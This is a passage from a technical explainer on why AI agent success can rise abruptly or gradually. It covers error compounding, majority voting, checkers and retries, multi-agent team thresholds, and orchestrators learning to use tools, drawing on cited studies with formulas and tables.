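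The sharpest collapse appears in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (Song and Cai, 2026), which varied the number of facts an agent had to track (the state size) and how strongly its actions depended on them, in three simulated environments. In the main environment, a puzzle about moving objects between rooms and containers, Claude Haiku 4.5 made 100 attempts at each of 16 settings. It succeeded every time at a state size of 5 and never at 20 or above. If each extra fact added the same risk, even a 97% success rate at size 5 would have fallen only to 89% at size 20.

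After every action, the agent wrote down what it believed about the state of the puzzle, and the researchers checked this record against the actual state. They then looked at failed runs near the boundary in which they could time both the first error in the record and the first invalid action. In 78% of these runs, the error in the record came first, usually by two steps, so the agent was already acting on false beliefs about the puzzle. These failures look more like the result of a memory limit than of independent errors accumulating steadily.

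Song and Cai call the pattern a phase transition only in a practical sense, for the sizes they tested. Of their three environments, only the object puzzle met the criteria they had set in advance for the main experiment, and all three were simulations with one agent design. They also varied task difficulty, while the question here is what happens when the agent improves. If the largest state that an agent can track grew gradually, its success on a puzzle of fixed size could rise steeply, but the study didn't follow models over time. The boundary also didn't rise with the models' general strength. It was at a state size of about 19 for GPT-4o mini, 16 for the larger GPT-4o, 14 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 10 for Llama-3 70B.

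### What the departures do to the transition

One way to compare these effects is by the Weibull shape *k*. If an agent's time horizon doubles at a steady pace and *k* stays the same, its success rate on tasks of a fixed length rises from 10% to 90% in 4.45 / *k* doublings. The values below are calculated from that formula.

| Shape *k* | Horizon doublings needed | Months, if the horizon doubles every seven | Months, if it doubles every four |
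|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 7.4 | 52 | 30 |
| 0.9 | 4.9 | 35 | 20 |
| 1 | 4.45 | 31 | 18 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 16 | 9 |

The first two rows span Hamilton's estimates for the best models and describe average success over many tasks. Differences in task difficulty flatten the rise in this average, as does any clustering of errors in a few bad runs. The last row is closer to what *Within-task hazards of AI agents* estimates for individual tasks. Its median estimate for leading models in the newer METR release, which depends on all the paper's assumptions, corresponds to a *k* of about 1.9. An agent's average success could therefore rise slowly while its success on any particular task rose about three times as fast.

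However, a higher *k* doesn't make the rise steeper for a given fall in the error rate. With a *k* of 2, doubling the horizon requires cutting the risk at every point in the task to a quarter. If the risk only halved every seven months, the horizon would take 14 months to double and the transition would again take 31 months. A high *k* implies an abrupt change only if horizons still double at the same pace, and in that case errors are becoming rarer faster than the horizon trend suggests.

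Growing context, forgotten instructions and overloaded memory can all make agents fail more suddenly as tasks get longer, and an improvement that removes one of these limits could make them succeed again just as suddenly. The evidence for such limits comes mostly from artificial tasks. There is stronger evidence, from METR's broader set of tasks, that the average success rate changes more gradually, but it is little help in predicting how quickly an agent will master any one task.

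## How do checking, retrying and voting change the curve?

The formula pⁿ applies to a system that gets one attempt at each step. A harness can instead ask a model the same question many times and return the most common answer, or use a checker to reject bad answers and ask again. Both methods can make a composite system much more reliable than the model inside it. Some versions also make task success rise faster as the model improves, an effect that a long chain of steps doesn't have if errors halve at a steady pace.

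### Majority voting

Suppose a harness asks a model the same yes-or-no question 1,001 times, the answers are independent, and the harness returns the majority answer. Raising each answer's chance of being right from 45% to 55% raises the majority's chance of being right from less than 0.1% to more than 99.9%.

The table shows how the transition narrows as the number of votes grows. The values come from the binomial distribution, and the last column assumes that the error rate of a single vote halves every seven months.

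| Votes | Accuracy per vote at 10% success | Accuracy per vote at 90% success | Width, in percentage points | Halvings of the error rate | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 90.0% | 80 | 3.17 | 22 |
| 11 | 31.8% | 68.2% | 36 | 1.10 | 7.7 |
| 101 | 43.7% | 56.3% | 13 | 0.37 | 2.6 |
| 1,001 | 48.0% | 52.0% | 4 | 0.12 | 0.8 |

A long chain of steps goes from 10% to 90% success after about 4.5 halvings of the error rate, whatever its length. A vote of 1,001 makes the same rise after about an eighth of one halving. With voting, then, steady progress in a component does produce an abrupt change in the whole system, within a month in this example.

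With more than two possible answers, the right one only has to be the most common to win a large vote. Suppose the right answer comes up 30% of the time and seven wrong answers come up 10% of the time each. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) gives a bound that puts the chance of failure with 1,001 votes below one in 50 million. But if one wrong answer comes up 35% of the time, a large vote will nearly always choose it.

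*PACE* also reports an experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options per question. The model scored 41% in a single pass and about 58% when the harness took the most common of 16 answers. Voting helped even though the model's average accuracy per answer was below 50%.

Shared errors weaken the effect. If any two votes have a correlation of ρ, then *K* votes are worth about

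K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, 1,001 votes are worth about ten, and adding more never takes the figure above ten. The transition then stays roughly as wide as in the 11-vote row of the table. Copies of one model share training data and habits, so some correlation is likely.

Letting the copies debate can make this worse. In the same experiment, five copies of Llama debated each question for three rounds. All five ended on the same wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five answers given independently. Debate scored 56.7%, slightly below the 16-answer vote but within the margin of error, and used more tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes).

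### What the general theorems cover

Mathematicians studied redundant systems long before language models existed. *The Shape of Node Reliability* (Brown and Mol, 2017) summarises results by Birnbaum, Esary and Saunders on systems whose parts each work independently with the same probability *p*. The results apply to what reliability theorists call coherent systems, which work when all their parts work, fail when all their parts fail, and never break because a failed part starts working.

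A coherent system has an S-shaped reliability curve if it can survive the loss of any one part and can't run on any one part alone. The system is exactly as reliable as a single part at one value of *p*, less reliable below that value, and more reliable above it.

For example, the rent assistant could run three separate searches and use the right figure if at least two of them find it. If each search is right with probability p, the assistant succeeds with probability 3p² − 2p³. Its success rate is 22% when each search is right 30% of the time, and 78% when each is right 70% of the time. An S-shaped curve need not be steep, though. Here, each search has to improve from about 20% to 80% accuracy to raise the assistant's success rate from 10% to 90%.

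Adding one part that must always work removes the crossing point, the accuracy above which a majority vote of three beats a single component. If an orchestrator with the same accuracy *p* must copy the voted figure into the answer, success falls to p × (3p² − 2p³), which is below *p* at every accuracy between 0 and 1. A chain of steps has the same weakness throughout, because every step must succeed.

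The curve can even fall if an extra working part can cause harm. Brown and Mol studied networks in which all the working nodes must be able to reach one another. In a line of six nodes, a newly working node may be cut off from the rest, so reliability drops as *p* rises from about 21% to 59%. A team of agents might behave similarly if each additional agent's work had to fit with everyone else's.

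A theorem by Friedgut and Kalai limits how wide the transition can be. Kalai and Mossel (2017), in *Sharp Thresholds for Monotone Non Boolean Functions and Social Choice Theory*, state it for systems in which a part's success never hurts and no part has a special position. Having no special position means that a rearrangement of the parts can put any part in any other's place without changing how the system behaves. The width of the transition for a system of *n* parts is then less than

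C / log n,

where *C* is a constant that doesn't depend on the system or its size. This limit shrinks slowly, halving when the number of parts grows from 100 to 10,000. Majority votes narrow much faster, in proportion to 1 / √n. Kalai and Mossel proved a slightly weaker limit for systems with more than two possible outcomes.

The theorem does not specify where the transition lies. A chain in which every step must succeed also meets the theorem's conditions, because every step matters equally, but its narrow transition lies just below 100% accuracy, and components take a long time to cross it. The transition of a majority vote lies near 50%, where gaining a few points of accuracy changes a component's error rate only slightly. Components therefore cross a narrow range of *p* quickly only if the range is far enough from 100%.

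The theorem also doesn't apply when a few parts dominate. If an orchestrator always follows its own judgement, the transition is as wide with 10,000 advisers as with ten. Most composite systems have an orchestrator, so the theorem is more useful for a pool of votes inside the system than for the whole system.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied voting to every step of a very long chain. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^D − 1 moves for *D* disks, so 20 disks need 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading reasoning models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks but failed almost completely as more were added.

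The MAKER system makes a separate model call for each move. Each call receives the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model returns the next move and the resulting position, which the harness passes to the next call.

The harness repeats each call until one answer leads every other by *k* votes. With a required lead of three, the sequence right, right, wrong, right, right gives the right answer leads of 1, 2, 1, 2 and 3, and voting stops. Meyerson and colleagues assumed the worst case, in which all the wrong votes agree. The right answer then wins with probability

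p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k),

and the chance of completing the puzzle is this probability raised to the power of the number of moves.

At 90% accuracy, the odds that a single vote is right are 9 to 1. If an answer must lead by three votes to win, the odds that the winning answer is right are 9 × 9 × 9, or 729, to 1. Without voting, a system with this accuracy would almost never complete 1,000 moves. It would complete them 25% of the time with a required lead of three votes and 98% of the time with a lead of five.

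The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, but it depends heavily on the accuracy of each vote. The values below are calculated from MAKER's formulas for a 90% chance of solving the 20-disk puzzle.

| Accuracy of one vote | Lead required | Average votes per move |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 403 | about 20,000 |
| 60% | 40 | 200 |
| 75% | 15 | 30 |
| 90% | 8 | 10 |
| 99% | 4 | 4 |

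In this worst case, no lead is large enough if accuracy is 50% or lower. Just above 50%, the task is possible in principle but takes an extremely large number of votes, and that number drops quickly as accuracy rises. A developer who could run 200 votes per move would first notice that the task had become feasible at about 60% accuracy, while one who could run only ten would not notice until 90%.

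For the full run, Meyerson and colleagues chose a three-vote lead and GPT-4.1 mini, a cheap model that doesn't reason at length before answering. The model made on the order of one error per 1,000 ordinary answers, so a single attempt at each move would have produced roughly 1,000 mistakes over the puzzle. With voting, the system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

To reduce shared errors, MAKER also discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Accuracy dropped to around 90% once answers passed about 700 tokens, apparently because the model's reasoning had become confused. When software repaired badly formatted answers instead of discarding them, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than independent errors would explain. Even in the successful run, one move needed 18 rounds of voting.

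The puzzle suited this method unusually well. The prompt supplied the strategy, so the model did not have to plan. The position of the disks contained all the information the next call needed, and each move had one correct answer, so the harness could count votes by exact match. The error rate also stayed about the same as disks were added. Few real projects divide into short steps with a single right answer, and a short ordinary program can solve this puzzle, as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge.

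Step size matters because long answers rarely match. If each call had to make 1,000 moves at 99% accuracy per move, MAKER's cost formula implies that solving the puzzle would cost more than 10,000 times as much as with one move per call.

MAKER is a clear case of an abrupt gain in a composite system, but the gain came from putting a new harness around an existing model. The formula predicts that a system with a fixed harness would pass through a threshold as its model gradually improved, but the experiment didn't test a series of improving models.

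### Easy and hard questions

More votes can also make a system less accurate. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, asked GPT-3.5 multiple-choice questions repeatedly and took the most common answer. On several tests, accuracy rose and then fell as they added votes. They attributed this to the mix of questions, because extra votes help when the right answer is the most likely one and hurt when a wrong answer is more likely.

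Suppose a model has an 85% chance of answering each easy yes-or-no question correctly and a 45% chance for each hard one, and a test contains equal numbers of both. A single call scores 65% on average. A majority vote over five calls raises this to 69%, because accuracy rises more on the easy questions than it falls on the hard ones. With more votes, accuracy on the easy questions can rise only slightly further, while accuracy on the hard ones keeps falling. The average score drops to about 58% with 101 votes and to 50% with 1,001.

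With enough votes, the system gets nearly every question either always right or always wrong, and a question switches from wrong to right when the correct answer becomes more likely than any single wrong answer. Voting therefore makes improvement on a single question abrupt much more reliably than it does for the average score on a varied test, where questions switch at different times.

### Checking and retrying

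A checker removes the need for the right answer to be the most common one. Suppose it always accepts right answers and always rejects wrong ones, and the harness keeps trying until it accepts. An agent that is right 20% of the time then needs five attempts on average, but it always succeeds in the end. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, give the expected cost of a chain of *n* steps as

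n(1 + c) / (1 − ε),

where ε is the chance that one attempt is wrong and *c* is the cost of a check relative to an attempt. There is no threshold at 50%. As the model improves, the cost falls smoothly and the success rate stays at 100%.

A checker also saves calls on long tasks. Zhao and colleagues constructed a family of tasks in which a wrong step leaves no later sign of the error. With a perfect checker, the number of calls needed grows in proportion to the number of steps. Without a checker, it grows slightly faster, because every step needs more votes as the chain gets longer.

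Real checkers make mistakes. If a checker accepts a wrong answer with probability *a* and rejects a right one with probability *r*, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is

q = εa / (εa + (1 − ε)(1 − r)).

Suppose the model is right 80% of the time, and the checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones. About 2.6% of accepted answers are then wrong, and a 100-step task succeeds 7% of the time. Requiring each answer to pass two independent checks cuts the share of accepted answers that are wrong to 0.28% and raises task success to 76%. A third check raises it to 97%. These gains depend on the checks failing independently, and a model that checks the same answer twice may well miss the same mistake both times.

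Extra retries can't compensate for a poor checker. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that allowing more retries makes the system less likely to run out of attempts, but doesn't change the share of accepted answers that are wrong. In the worst case, where no later step can repair an accepted error, that share must be below about 1 in 1,950 to guarantee 95% success over 100 steps.

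Liu and colleagues illustrate how many attempts retrying takes with a hypothetical 100-step task. The checker rejects half of all attempts, at most 1 in 5,000 accepted answers is wrong, and the system may try each step up to 12 times. The system then completes the task successfully more than 95.6% of the time and makes fewer than 200 attempts on average, although the limit allows 1,200.

These calculations assume that each retry is a fresh attempt. If the harness leaves rejected answers in the transcript, the model may repeat the mistakes in them, as some models did in the running-total experiments. Restarting each attempt from the last accepted result avoids this if that result is correct and contains everything the next attempt needs.

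The next table compares how these methods affect a 100-step task, again assuming that the error rate of a single attempt halves every seven months. The imperfect checker is the one in the example above, with unlimited retries.

| Method | Accuracy of one attempt at 10% task success | Accuracy of one attempt at 90% task success | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt per step | 97.7% | 99.9% | 31 |
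| Imperfect checker, one check | 82% | 99.0% | 29 |
| Voting with a lead of three | 78% | 91% | 9 |
| Perfect checker, up to ten attempts | 31% | 50% | 3 |

With a perfect checker and ten attempts per step, the transition covers about 18 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 2.2 points for a single attempt, but it takes about a tenth of the time. A step fails only if all ten attempts fail, which happens with probability ε¹⁰, where ε is the chance that one attempt fails. A small relative fall in ε therefore produces a much larger relative fall in failures. Requiring the winning answer to lead by three votes has a similar effect, because it cubes the odds of an error.

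The imperfect checker makes the task feasible much earlier but hardly shortens the transition. It catches a roughly fixed proportion of errors, so the remaining errors decline at about the same pace as they would without it. If the share of wrong answers the checker accepts also fell at that pace, the transition would take about half as long, as it does for agents that get better at repairing their errors. Checking therefore produces an abrupt rise only if there are several attempts that can fail independently or if the checker is improving too.

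Zhao and colleagues tested some of their predictions on GPT-6 Astra, a frontier model from OpenAI. Each task was a chain of 16 arithmetic steps on large whole numbers. They predicted from the model's error rate of 4.9% per step that it would complete 45% of the chains without help, and it completed 51 out of 100. When a program checked the result after every four steps and made the model retry if the result was wrong, only one of 100 chains failed. This took the equivalent of about 25 model calls per chain on average, compared with 16 for a single attempt at each step.

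In this test the checking program could calculate the right answer itself, which a checker of real work usually can't. Zhao and colleagues also found that error rates varied sharply between points in a chain, so a single average error rate didn't describe the model's repeated answers well. Retrying helps least at points where the model is nearly always wrong.

### A reported threshold at 45%

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) concludes that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This threshold is the reverse of the one for majority voting, which helps when accuracy is above the threshold.

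They compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In independent teams, the agents worked separately and the harness joined their outputs without a vote. Centralised teams had an orchestrator, decentralised teams discussed the task among themselves, and hybrid teams combined the two. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, in 260 combinations. They gave all the systems the same tools and similar computing budgets, so an agent in a team had fewer turns than an agent working alone.

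The 45% figure comes from a regression, a formula fitted to all the results. One term allows the benefit of extra agents to change in a straight line as the single agent's accuracy rises, and the threshold is where that line crosses zero. Any straight line that isn't flat crosses zero somewhere, so the calculation can't show whether the benefit changes suddenly or gradually.

The location of the crossing is also uncertain. Kim and colleagues calculated it by dividing the coefficient for the number of agents, 0.040, by the coefficient for its interaction with single-agent accuracy, 0.236. The interaction is statistically significant, but the coefficient for the number of agents is not (95% confidence interval −0.074 to 0.155). Even if the interaction coefficient is exactly 0.236, the crossing could be anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average single-agent accuracy to 0.7 above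 it.

The averages for each set of tasks give only mixed support for a threshold.

| Tasks | Single agent | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 31.9% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 34.4% | 27.8% |
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | 50.6% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 28.2% |
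| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 62.1% |

Financial analysis accounts for nearly all the gains below 45%, and PlanCraft for nearly all the losses above it. Kim and colleagues themselves attribute both results to the tasks' structure. Several agents can research different parts of a financial question at once, but crafting an object in Minecraft takes a short sequence of dependent steps, so dividing the work doesn't help. Centralised teams did worse on Terminal-Bench, even though it is below the supposed threshold. On WorkBench, which is well above the threshold, decentralised teams improved the score from 62.9% to 66.4%.

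*PACE* includes 18 of these comparisons, all between single agents and centralised teams on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. The teams scored higher in five, but 4.2 percentage points lower on average. Kim and colleagues used only 20 tasks per combination on these two tests, so one task changes a score by five percentage points.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also gives a simple model of how such a threshold could arise. Suppose that in each round of discussion a wrong agent has an 18% chance of switching to the right answer, and a right agent a 22% chance of switching to a wrong one. Discussion then raises average accuracy if accuracy starts below 45% and lowers it if accuracy starts above 45%. *PACE* notes that rates in this ratio fit the threshold reported by Kim and colleagues, but that nobody measured the rates themselves.

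Even in this model, the change at 45% is gradual. A group that starts at 40% accuracy gains two points in the first round, and one that starts at 50% loses two. Kim and colleagues likewise found that performance rose in a straight line with their index of model capability, with no sign of faster gains among the strongest models they tested. But their formula predicted only about 37% of the variation in results it had not been fitted to, so it could easily have missed a sharp change on a particular task.

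## Can an orchestrator suddenly become able to use a stronger tool?

The orchestrator in a composite system can hand work to a more capable tool, such as a code runner, a specialist program or a stronger model. The tool may be excellent long before the orchestrator can use it properly. As the orchestrator improves, how suddenly the system benefits depends largely on what happens when an attempt to use the tool fails.

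### When a failed call costs nothing

To benefit from its code runner, the rent assistant has to recognise when a question needs exact arithmetic, write a program that does the right calculation, and use the output correctly in its answer. If these three skills are independent, the chance *q* that all three go right is the product of their success rates.

Let *B* be the assistant's task success without the tool, and *T* its task success when it uses the tool properly. If the assistant can fall back on its usual method after a failed call, at no cost, its task success is

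S = qT + (1 − q)B.

This formula and the variant below are simple illustrations that do not come from a published study.

Suppose the assistant completes 20% of its tasks unaided and would complete 95% if it used the code runner properly. If each skill works half the time, *q* is 12.5% and task success is 29%. If each skill works 90% of the time, *q* is 73% and task success is 75%. With a weaker tool, where *T* is 40%, the same improvement in skill raises task success only from 23% to 35%.

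The rise from 29% to 75% is large, but the formula doesn't make it sudden. Raising every skill by one percentage point adds about 0.6 points to task success when the skills are at 50%, and about 1.8 points when they are at 90%. If the error rate of each skill halves every seven months, the rise from 29% to 75% takes about 16 months.

But a new tool arrives all at once, and how much difference it makes depends on the orchestrator's skill. Replacing the weaker tool with the stronger one adds 7 percentage points to task success if each skill is at 50%, and 40 if each is at 90%. Gradual progress in the orchestrator can therefore make later tool releases feel much more abrupt to users.

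### When a failed call loses the task

Failed calls usually do some harm. The assistant may run out of time, overwrite a file, or use a wrong number. In the extreme case, every failed call makes the whole task fail, and an assistant that always relies on the tool succeeds with probability *qT*. It does better without the tool until *q* exceeds *B* / *T*. In the example, this threshold is 0.2 / 0.95, or 21%, which requires each skill to work about 60% of the time.

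The orchestrator's best score is then max(*B*, *qT*), the higher of its unaided score and its score with the tool. The table is for the stronger tool.

| Success rate of each skill | *q* | Failed calls cost nothing | Failed calls lose the task, tool always used | Failed calls lose the task, better method chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 29% | 12% | 20% |
| 60% | 22% | 36% | 21% | 21% |
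| 70% | 34% | 46% | 33% | 33% |
| 80% | 51% | 58% | 49% | 49% |
| 90% | 73% | 75% | 69% | 69% |

An assistant that could accurately estimate its own chances of success would switch from never using the tool to always using it as its skills passed 60%. Anyone watching its behaviour would see an abrupt change. But its task success rate would not jump, because the two methods are equally good at that point. The rate would stay flat until the switch, then rise from the same level.

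The score itself jumps only if the switch comes late. Suppose a developer turns the code runner off after some early failures and tries it again only when each skill has reached 90%. Task success then goes from 20% to 69% in a day, even though the skills improved gradually. Switching too early lowers task success. With each skill at 50%, an assistant that always uses the tool completes 12% of its tasks instead of 20%.

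Differences between tasks make the switch to the tool more gradual. On a question that the assistant would get right 5% of the time unaided, using the tool improves accuracy once *q* exceeds about 5%, but on a question that it would get right 80% of the time, *q* has to reach 84%. An orchestrator that can tell these questions apart will start using the tool on the hardest ones and extend it to easier ones as *q* rises.

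### Weaker models that gained little or lost ground

Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) reported an early sign of a threshold in *Toolformer*. They had a language model insert possible tool calls into ordinary text, ran the calls, and kept those whose results made the following words easier to predict. They then trained the model on the text with these calls included.

They repeated this with five models, from 124 million to 6.7 billion parameters, and three tools: a calculator, a question-answering system and a Wikipedia search engine. Models with 124 and 355 million parameters did about as well without the tools as with them. The benefit appeared at around 775 million parameters and remained large in the biggest model, even though that model was also better without tools. The exception was Wikipedia search, which helped smaller models too, possibly because it is easier to use. They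 tested no model between 355 and 775 million parameters, so the results can't show how sharply the ability appeared.

In another experiment in the same paper, a small change to a setting outside the largest model took it from rarely calling a tool to almost always calling one, while its score on a set of factual questions rose by seven points. The setting determined when the model could start a tool call. When a call had to be the model's single most likely next move, it made one on 8.5% of the questions and scored 19.3%. When a call only had to be among the three most likely moves, it made one on 99.3% and scored 26.3%.

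*Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) followed the orchestrator's skills more closely. RCA, or root cause analysis, here means finding the faulty service in a large online system made of many small ones. The study used 375 recorded failures and four Qwen models. Basic tools fetched measurements and flagged unusual ones, while diagnostic tools returned a ranked list of suspects. The table shows the effect of adding the diagnostic tools to the basic ones.

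| Model | Runs that used a diagnostic tool | Correct service ranked first, basic tools only | Correct service ranked first, diagnostic tools added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.8% | 59.6% | 45.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 61.3% | 49.9% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 91.5% | 63.9% | 69.2% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 94.0% | 64.0% | 78.0% |

Each of the three Qwen3 models was weak in a different skill. Qwen3-8B hardly ever used the diagnostic tools, which is a failure of recognition. Qwen3-235B-A22B often framed the request badly. It narrowed the time window in about a third of its calls to the tool that combines the evidence, and in those calls the tool's first suspect was right 53% of the time instead of 83%. Qwen3-32B got suspects as accurate as the strongest model's, but rejected nearly a third of the correct ones.

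The 8B model almost never used the diagnostic tools, while the 32B model used them in most runs. Adding the tools lowered the 8B model's results by 14 points and raised the 32B model's by 4. Tool use changed much more than results did, as it would near the point where *q* equals *B* / *T*. The models are too far apart in size to show how sudden either change was.

Qwen3-8B also lost accuracy because of tools that it almost never called, an effect that neither formula includes. Luo and colleagues found that the larger set of tools disrupted the model's own search. Its runs grew from 10.1 to 11.7 steps on average and contained more malformed calls. So offering a tool can lower *B* as well as raise *T*. Most of the loss came from one of the three test systems, where accuracy dropped by 34 points.

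Replacing the whole harness can also affect weak and strong models differently. *The Harness Effect* (Ali, Novik and colleagues, 2026) compared an older agent loop with a new harness that the software company Writer sells, running six models on the same 22 office tasks under each. Each model received a score in each of eight areas of work. With the new harness, 30 of the 48 scores improved, 11 stayed about the same and 7 fell. All seven falls were on the three weaker models, and six were in the areas that depend most on orchestration, such as calling outside tools and carrying out multi-step procedures.

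The average gains varied gradually across the models, even though this result looks like a threshold. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gains were +0.079, +0.073, +0.050, +0.028, +0.010 and −0.031. They rose almost linearly with each model's score under the old loop. As with the 45% threshold for adding agents, the point where such a line crosses zero is not evidence of a sudden change.

The new harness also let models delegate work to other agents, which the old one didn't. Ali and colleagues say this feature has a "capability floor" because only two models used it reliably. But the six scores were 0.86, 0.85, 0.70, 0.58, 0.45 and 0.42, which again looks more like a gradual decline. The evidence is also thin, because Writer was testing its own product with language models as judges, and Ali and colleagues treat the quality differences as too small to be statistically significant with 22 tasks.

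In *OptAgent*, Jiang, Xu and Dong (2026) varied the orchestrator's model separately from the model used for the agents it directs. Their system answers questions about the energy use of buildings. The orchestrator writes a plan and assigns its steps to 11 specialist agents, which have 72 tools between them. The study tried each of five models in both roles, giving 25 pairings, and ran 53 test questions on each pairing in three planning modes.

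The choice of orchestrator mattered much more than the choice of specialist. With the strongest orchestrator, GPT-4o mini, accuracy exceeded 90% even with weak specialists and the worst planning mode. Strong specialists didn't help a weak orchestrator much, because it assigned them the wrong subtasks or assigned subtasks in the wrong order.

Individual runs tended to succeed or fail completely. Half scored above 70%, 46% scored below 30%, and only about 4% fell in between. A wrong plan at the start usually ruined the rest of the run. The share of successful runs can still rise gradually as the orchestrator improves, so this split doesn't imply that a slightly better orchestrator would take the system from failing to succeeding.

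Results also did not always improve with size. A 4-billion-parameter orchestrator failed completely 49% of the time, compared with 45% for one with 1.7 billion. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the smallest model followed instructions literally, while the medium one tried to plan and did it badly. That would fit the case of switching too early, where a model starts to use an ability before it is good enough to benefit from it. However, the models are small or old, and "accuracy" here means agreement with a prepared list of agents, tools and settings, so a different plan that worked would score lower.

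### Small models that gained a great deal

Small models can gain a lot from a strong tool, which is evidence against the idea that such tools are useless below some level of skill. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tested twelve models on puzzles in which a model must rearrange a list by swapping neighbouring items. On puzzles that needed more than 20 swaps, the models solved between 17% and 42% by written reasoning alone, and between 76% and 94% with access to a program that finds exact solutions.

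Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, was at the bottom of both ranges, and OpenAI's o3-mini did best with the solver. Qwen's remaining failures were mostly mistakes in passing information to and from the solver, such as bad formatting or miscopying. If we assume that the solver never errs and that a failed call loses the task, *q* was about 76% for Qwen and 94% for o3-mini, both far above the point at which the tool starts to help.

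Connecting the solver raised the small model's score by 59 points in one step, but the jump came from adding a component and would have happened at any skill level in the tested range. Guo and colleagues did not test solvers that make mistakes, with which the model would have to judge when to trust an answer.

Bellam (2026) compared models of different sizes more systematically in *How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents*, after publicly registering the hypotheses and tests. In 500 tasks, nine open models tried to find the functions a programmer would have to change to fix a reported problem. Some had only basic text search, while others could also search by meaning and look up how parts of the code were connected. An answer counted as correct if the model's first ten suggestions included every function the real fix changed.

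The extra tools raised the scores of Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters by 6 to 10 percentage points. Even the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, went from 1% to 7%. The 32-billion-parameter model gained only 3 points, which narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. In a placebo condition, the tools looked the same but returned random pieces of code. With these placebo tools, most models did no better than with text search, and two small ones did worse, so the gain came from the information that the real tools returned.

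Another experiment helps explain why small models gained more. Bellam put the right functions into the results of one text search, before the model's first turn, and measured how often this turned a run into a success. In runs where the model would not otherwise have seen the right code, the change led to success about 9% of the time at 1.7 billion parameters, 24% at 4 billion and 40% at 32 billion. The large model was therefore much better at using the right code once it had it. But with text search alone it already came across that code in 63% of runs, compared with 27% and 37% for the two smaller models, so there were fewer runs in which the tools could provide code it would otherwise have missed.

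In a different harness, where the 32-billion-parameter model had to search through a plain command line, it found the code less than half as often without the extra tools. Adding them raised its score by 10 points instead of 3. How much a model gains from the same tools can thus depend on how well the rest of the harness already works.

Small models did not catch up, though. A 4-billion-parameter model with the extra tools still scored 4.6 points below the 32-billion-parameter model without them.

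Stronger models can also be slower to start looking for a tool. *LOMEKWI* (Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu, 2026) tested this with a game about locked doors. Examining a door produces a random key and a shard. With a limited number of actions, a player can either keep examining doors until every key has turned up or combine the right two kinds of shard into a machine that produces any key.

They divide success into

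S = CRE + G,

where *C* is the chance of holding the right parts, *R* the chance of building the machine once the player holds them, *E* the chance of winning once it exists, and *G* the chance of winning without it. This closely resembles the rent assistant's formula, except that it counts wins exactly and makes no assumption about independence.

Larger models generally succeeded more often overall, but they were less likely to build the machine when they already had the parts. Claude Opus 4.8 built it less often than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues report a similar pattern in long-division problems, where models could either do the division themselves or try a set of unlabelled tools, one of which returned the answer. A stronger model has less reason to look for a tool because a higher *B* raises the threshold *B* / *T*. Which method is faster on average in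 the game also depends on the number of doors and kinds of shard, so not building the machine may sometimes have been sensible.

### Interfaces, training and unaided ability

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from differences in how hard the tools are to use. An exact solver needs a correctly written puzzle and returns a finished answer, so even a 7-billion-parameter model can use it most of the time. Wikipedia search was the easiest to use of the three tools in *Toolformer* and the one that helped the smallest models. Thresholds are more likely for tools that require judgement about when to call them, what query to send and whether to trust the result.

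The most striking example comes from the fault-diagnosis study. Luo and colleagues also tested models that had a general Python interface instead of ready-made tools and had to program the whole analysis themselves. The three Qwen3 models ranked the correct service first in 15%, 40% and 36% of cases. Qwen3.7-Plus did so in 85%, which was higher than its score with any set of ready-made tools. With the basic tools, Qwen3-235B-A22B and Qwen3.7-Plus had both scored about 64%.

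So the newer model scored no higher than the older one with basic tools, but 50 points higher with Python. Users of a Python-based system would have seen an abrupt jump if the newer model had replaced the older one, and the scores with basic tools would not have predicted it. But the underlying progress may not have been smooth. The two models belong to different generations, and no one tested versions between them to find when the ability to write a good analysis appeared.

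Developers can also reduce how capable an orchestrator needs to be by changing the harness. In *OptAgent*'s one-stage mode, the orchestrator had to plan with the full technical descriptions of all 72 tools. In two-stage mode, it first chose tools from a short list and then read the full descriptions of only those. On average across the benchmark, the system used 22% of the expected tools in one-stage mode and 69% in two-stage mode. The models were the same in both modes, so most of the shortfall in one-stage mode came from how the tools were presented.

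Training can supply the missing skills. *ToolOrchestra* trained a model with 8 billion parameters to direct stronger ones, so a small orchestrator isn't necessarily poor. Bellam also suggests training small models on the output of tools, because these models often fail to act on the right answer when a tool returns it.

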